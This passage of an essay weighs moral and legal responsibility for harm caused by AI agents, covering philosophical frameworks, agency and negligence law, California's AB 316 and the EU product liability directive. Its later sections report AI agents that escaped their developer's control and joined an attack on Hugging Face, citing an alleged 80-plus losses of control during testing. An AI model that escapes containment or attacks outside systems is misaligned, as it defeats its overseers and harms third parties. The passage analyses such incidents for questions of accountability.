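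Some newer accounts focus on the relationship between people and AI systems, which *From Assistants to Agents* (2026), an article in *AI and Ethics*, calls co-agency. *Behind the Paper* argues that an AI system's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, institutional goals and technical design, so we cannot understand responsibility by looking only at the machine or only at its user.

*From Fear to Framework*, by the same author, divides an arrangement into four dimensions: who starts an action, what decisions are delegated and how serious they are, who can review or stop them, and who answers for the result. In the landlord's office, the agents start each filing and choose whom to sue. That is a serious decision, but the clerk has only 72 seconds to review it and cannot see the bank records. The landlord should therefore answer for the eviction, and owes the tenant redress and owes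 future tenants a stronger check. The four dimensions are useful for finding mismatches between the power an organisation delegates and the control it keeps, though the requirement of meaningful human control already covers much of this.

Keles (2025), in *Distributed Virtue and the Phantom Agent*, extends virtue ethics, the study of good character, to combinations of people and AI. A cockpit is safe partly because the pilots are attentive and partly because the autopilot is predictable. Keles cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which followed problems with pilot training, heavy reliance on the autopilot and confusion when it disengaged. On this reading, the crew and machine together lacked practical wisdom, even if the pilots were not generally unwise and the machine was not badly designed. Similarly, a trading firm could show greed through the goal it gives its software and the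 culture of its staff.

One objection is that virtues require intentions and feelings, and Keles accepts that current AI has neither. Keles replies that we already call software trustworthy or a process fair, and that we can define these words more exactly by examining how the parts work together to achieve moral values. This is reasonable if "virtue" means a dependable pattern of good results. Virtue in this sense does not give the system a conscience, and Keles still expects people to answer for what the system does. The landlord's office, including its agents, lacked diligence, but the tenant can get an apology and a remedy only from the people and organisations behind it.

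Both accounts would be more useful if researchers tested them. *From Fear to Framework* describes its examples as illustrations rather than empirical findings. Researchers could ask several assessors to rate the same workplace on the four dimensions and see whether they agree. They could then check whether more errors go uncaught in workplaces with serious decisions and weak oversight. If assessors often disagreed, or their ratings predicted nothing, the framework could prompt discussion but not measure risk.

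A more distinctive prediction of distributed virtue is that the same person and the same AI model can behave more or less carefully depending on how they work together. The landlord could test this by giving a random half of a group of clerks a screen that includes bank records, then counting how many planted errors each half catches. The experiments on teams of AI agents support the general idea, since a model's behaviour alone did not predict how a team would behave.

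Keles also suggests that AI systems state how confident they are, so that people know when to look more closely. This needs careful testing, because a system that reported the same high confidence in every debt might be right on average but would not help the clerk find the one mistake. A useful system would report lower confidence in a debt when there is an unmatched payment of the same amount.

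### The same eviction under five frameworks

The five main philosophical frameworks differ most clearly over the clerk, and over the version of the case in which everybody was careful.

| Framework | What makes someone responsible | Does the clerk answer to the tenant? | Who answers if everybody was careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless responsibility | Helping to cause the harm | By default, but the clerk has a good excuse | Everyone involved who has no such excuse |
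| Group agency | Being an agent with moral judgement, information and control | Only for the clerk's own role | The company, if it had reasonable access to the truth |
| Complicity | Intentionally taking part in a shared wrong | Only if the clerk knew that nobody checked the debts | Nobody |
| Social connection | Contributing to an unjust structure | No, but the clerk shares a duty to seek reform | Everyone who contributes, but only for reform |
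| Moral entanglement | Having one's own agency mixed with the system's | Perhaps, if the connection is strong enough | The makers and the landlord |

Under several of these frameworks, somebody is responsible in the careful version because responsibility requires less than culpability. Young asks people to change the system, and Goetze asks them to make amends. Matthias could accept both of these duties, and Kiener's too. Group agency challenges his view more directly because it allows a company to be culpable when none of its employees is.

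### If everyone is responsible, will anyone act?

Sharing responsibility widely could encourage the neglect it is supposed to prevent. Floridi warns that "distributed" too often turns into "diffused". But he expects his rule to have the opposite effect, because the more people have to answer for a harm, the more likely one of them is to call for caution.

The evidence gives limited support to this hope. Darley and Latané's lone bystanders helped more often than those in groups, and in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, appointing one safety lead worked better than making every AI coder responsible. AI coders cannot be ashamed or pay a fine, so their behaviour does not show how people would respond to Floridi's rule. But the three cyclists could also see one another and knew what to do, whereas employees at four companies in a delegation chain may not know that the others exist.

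An organisation can avoid this problem by naming one person to prevent a harm, as Thompson recommends, while keeping others answerable if it happens. This is compatible with Floridi's theory, in which individuals keep their responsibilities when a network is also responsible. It also fits Young's model, in which people with more power to change a structure have a greater responsibility to change it. The landlord, for example, can order a search for missing payments tomorrow, while a clerk, a court and a software company might take months to agree on one.

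### Responsibility without fault

The other general objection is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not have prevented. Floridi replies that some responsibility is tragic, meaning that people are responsible through bad luck. In other cases, he adds, people who know the rule in advance can take precautions or stay out of the network.

Advance notice helps people less when they cannot afford to leave. Floridi concedes that a successful executive can challenge a bad policy or resign more easily than a young employee. The landlord's clerk is in the weaker position, and a notice on the office wall would not give the clerk access to the bank records.

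Whether the objection succeeds also depends on what responsibility involves. Floridi describes responsible agents as open to praise and blame, but also says the purpose is to prevent harm rather than blame or punish. If faultless responsibility includes blame, it is unfair to people who took every reasonable precaution. A duty to explain what happened or help put it right is easier to defend, because the tenant did nothing wrong either and somebody has to bear the loss.

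The cost of repairing the damage should fall mainly on those who chose to use the agents, profit from them and can afford it. The landlord could compensate the tenant out of the money the agents saved. It would be unfair to take any of the compensation from the clerk's wages, but it would be fair to ask the clerk to tell the tenant how the office approved the filing.

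## How the law assigns liability for what agents do

The law often makes one person pay for harm that another caused while working for them, even if the person paying did nothing wrong. Most of the rules for this predate AI, and several assume that the delegate is human.

### When the delegate is a person

Agency law determines when one party's acts bind another. An employee who orders supplies binds the employer if the employer authorised the order, or if the employer's own conduct led the seller to believe the order was authorised. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense because it is not a legal person. Courts generally treat software as a tool of whoever uses it.

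For outsiders, the result is often the same as if an employee had acted. The bank that accepted the 90-day deposit can probably hold the treasurer's firm to it, because the firm gave the software access to its account. Almost every US state has adopted a law under which automated systems can form a contract that no person has reviewed. But the firm itself is worse off. A human agent owes the principal care and loyalty and may have to pay for ignoring instructions. The firm can't sue its software sub-agent, so it would need a claim against a supplier.

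Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. The claimant must show that the wrongdoer was an employee and committed a legal wrong, such as negligence, and that the wrong was connected closely enough to the work. If a human rent collector had carelessly overlooked the tenant's payment, the landlord could be liable even if the landlord had chosen and trained the collector well.

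That claim fails with an AI agent, because software has no duty of care to breach. A landlord who replaces rent collectors with AI agents may therefore reduce what a wronged tenant can claim. The clerk is still an employee, but a court may find that someone who had 72 seconds per filing and no bank records wasn't careless.

Courts or legislators could treat an agent's mistake as if an employee had made it, which would stop companies from escaping liability by automating. They would have to decide what counts as a mistake for a machine, because an agent that wrongly sues one tenant in 200 may still be more accurate than a careful person. They would also need to limit the company's liability when an agent departs from its task, since employers usually don't pay for harm an employee causes on a private errand.

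### Negligence and the autonomy defence

In a negligence claim, the tenant can sue the people who built, supplied or used the agents, so the legal status of the software matters less. Under California's general rule, as summarised in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The tenant would have to identify a careless act, such as relying on payment records after repeated complaints, and show that it caused foreseeable harm. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

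An agent's independence can make causation harder to establish. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, tort law ties responsibility to human action and allows defences when harm has an independent cause. A supplier might argue that an agent's unexpected choice was such a cause. Air Canada similarly suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

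In California, AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy organisation.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The landlord can't tell a court that the ranking agent chose this tenant by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen the error or that the supplier was more at fault.

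These arguments are hard to separate, because a company that says it couldn't have foreseen what its agent would do is relying on the same unpredictability as one that says the agent acted alone. Courts will have to decide how much of the forbidden defence companies can still use as evidence about foreseeability. AB 316 also creates no new duty of care, so a negligence claim against a landlord who took every reasonable precaution would still fail.

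### Liability for a defective product

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), claimants must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. They don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect.

The directive replaces rules from 1985 and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although an old agent could count as a new product after a substantial update.

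One provision addresses Matthias's worry about machines that learn. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody, not just the company itself, could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, unless a country has removed this defence for that type of product. Suppliers may struggle to use this defence for agents that break rules under pressure, because researchers have already published many examples of this behaviour.

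The directive also suits products with parts from several companies. If a faulty model makes a finished agent unsafe, an injured person can claim from the maker of the model or the maker of the agent, and the two are jointly and severally liable. A company that puts its own brand on somebody else's agent counts as a manufacturer, but a landlord who only uses the agent does not.

The law also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The court also presumes a defect if a product can't keep a log that the law requires, which gives suppliers a reason to build in good records.

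The biggest restriction is on who can claim and for what. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What a defective agent causes | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian's injury | Yes |
| Loss of someone's private photos, with no free way to recover them | Yes |
| Loss of a company's customer database | No, because companies can't claim |
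| A firm's wage money locked in a 90-day deposit | No, for the same reason, and because the loss is purely financial |
| A job applicant's rejection because of discrimination | Not for the discrimination alone |
| A tenant's wrongful eviction | Probably not for losing the home, but perhaps for a medically recognised illness that results |

The French trade publication ActuIA points out in *Agents IA* (2026) that a seller of AI agents will be liable for harm to people even when the seller is not at fault, but that this no-fault liability will not cover money people lose. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

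### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Victims of other kinds of loss have to rely mainly on national law, which often requires them to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to what an AI system did. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

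In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and does not itself give people harmed by AI, such as an evicted tenant, a right to compensation.

Liability for harm during testing is also disputed. Jahangir's podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) covers who should be responsible when an agent causes harm before its developer has released it. The product directive applies to products on the market or in service, so it may not cover an experiment that goes wrong. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers development and testing too.

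### Terms that leave the risk with users

When no law assigns a loss to the supplier, the contract often leaves it with the user. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The documents generally gave users the rights to the tools' output and made them responsible for checking it. They treated whatever an agent did as the user's own use of the product, however independently the agent had acted.

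Under Anthropic's consumer terms, customers used its services, including the actions these performed, solely at their own risk. The terms capped the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer had paid. Replit and Cursor required users to cover certain losses or legal claims against the companies. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over its models' output, but not if they had disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

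Treude considers this allocation coherent when a person closely supervises an assistant, but less clearly adequate when an agent makes many changes alone. A programmer can read a suggested line before accepting it, but the treasurer could not review the sub-agent's deposit before it was made. Compensation capped at $100 would cover little of the $50,000 the firm needed for wages.

The study covered only coding tools, and it analysed what their terms contain, not whether courts would enforce them. A contract can't normally take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it, so any promise the landlord made not to sue the supplier wouldn't normally bind the tenant. The European Union also forbids suppliers to use a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person for damage that the product directive covers.

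### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose starting from the kind of agent instead of the contract. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their proposal, which borrows from medieval English law, where ordinary dogs, dangerous animals with owners, wild foxes and wolves were treated differently. The researchers sort AI systems by risk and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

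| Category | Risk | Accountable owner? | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dog | Low | Yes | New York City's chatbot for business owners | The owner fixes mistakes and compensates victims |
| Dangerous dog | High | Yes | A system that prioritises emergency patients | Closer regulation, with the owner liable |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have modified | Mostly tolerated, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless |
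| Wolf | High | No | A network of agents that earns money and creates more agents | Existing law may offer nobody to hold liable |

New York's chatbot told business owners that they could take a share of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Under the proposal, the city is responsible for those answers even though nobody at City Hall wrote them. Risk also depends on how people use a system. For example, an owner who followed the chatbot's advice to fire an employee for reporting sexual harassment could do serious harm.

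Under the proposal, the landlord's agents would count as dangerous dogs, because they can cause people to lose their homes and have an obvious owner. The proposal is less helpful on how to divide liability between that owner and the supplier. It also needs a rule for owners who lose control of their agents. Society may need to stop an agent that nobody controls, as medieval England set out to eliminate its wolves, but the people who released the agent shouldn't escape liability by calling it wild.

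Farrar cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents had escaped control, but OpenAI had built and run them, so by the proposal's own test of accountability they look more like dangerous dogs on the loose than wolves.

### California's suit against OpenAI

About 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the AI evaluator METR. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

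The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave unpredictably and destructively, removed safeguards for experiments, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

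California treats OpenAI's knowledge that its agents were unpredictable as a reason to have contained them better. This reverses the usual argument, made by Matthias, that a maker's inability to predict a machine is a reason not to blame the maker. California's argument is persuasive if OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm, even if it couldn't have predicted the target. It is also close to Thompson's rule that an executive should answer for the kinds of mistakes that are likely to happen.

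Among the allegations, missed signs of earlier escapes would be the strongest evidence of foreseeability, because they would show that the containment had already failed. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only incidents before the attack could have warned the company, and the total doesn't show how many of the 80 came before it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories took similar precautions, that might support an argument that OpenAI acted reasonably by industry standards. But if every major laboratory had identified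 the danger, it would also be harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

California is relying on its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per agent for both defendants, the penalties would total $3.5 million. They could be far higher if it counted every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled.

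### Paying without being to blame

A court can order a company to pay under product liability even if its engineers took every reasonable precaution. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's careless act even if it tried hard to prevent it. These rules can be defended without any finding of blame, because they compensate victims and encourage companies to be careful.

Even a finding of negligence doesn't always show moral fault. Courts compare defendants with a reasonable person, so someone who did their best but lacked the necessary skill can still be found negligent. Conversely, a culpable person may owe nothing because the victim can't prove causation or the law doesn't recognise the loss. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. A developer that benefits from such a gap may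 still have behaved badly.

If the landlord's insurer settles the tenant's claim for $10,000 without admitting fault, the tenant can pay for a new home but may never learn why the landlord sued. At a trial, the tenant might learn that the landlord had ignored complaints, which would be a reason to blame the landlord, or that everyone had been careful. The tenant's losses would be the same either way.
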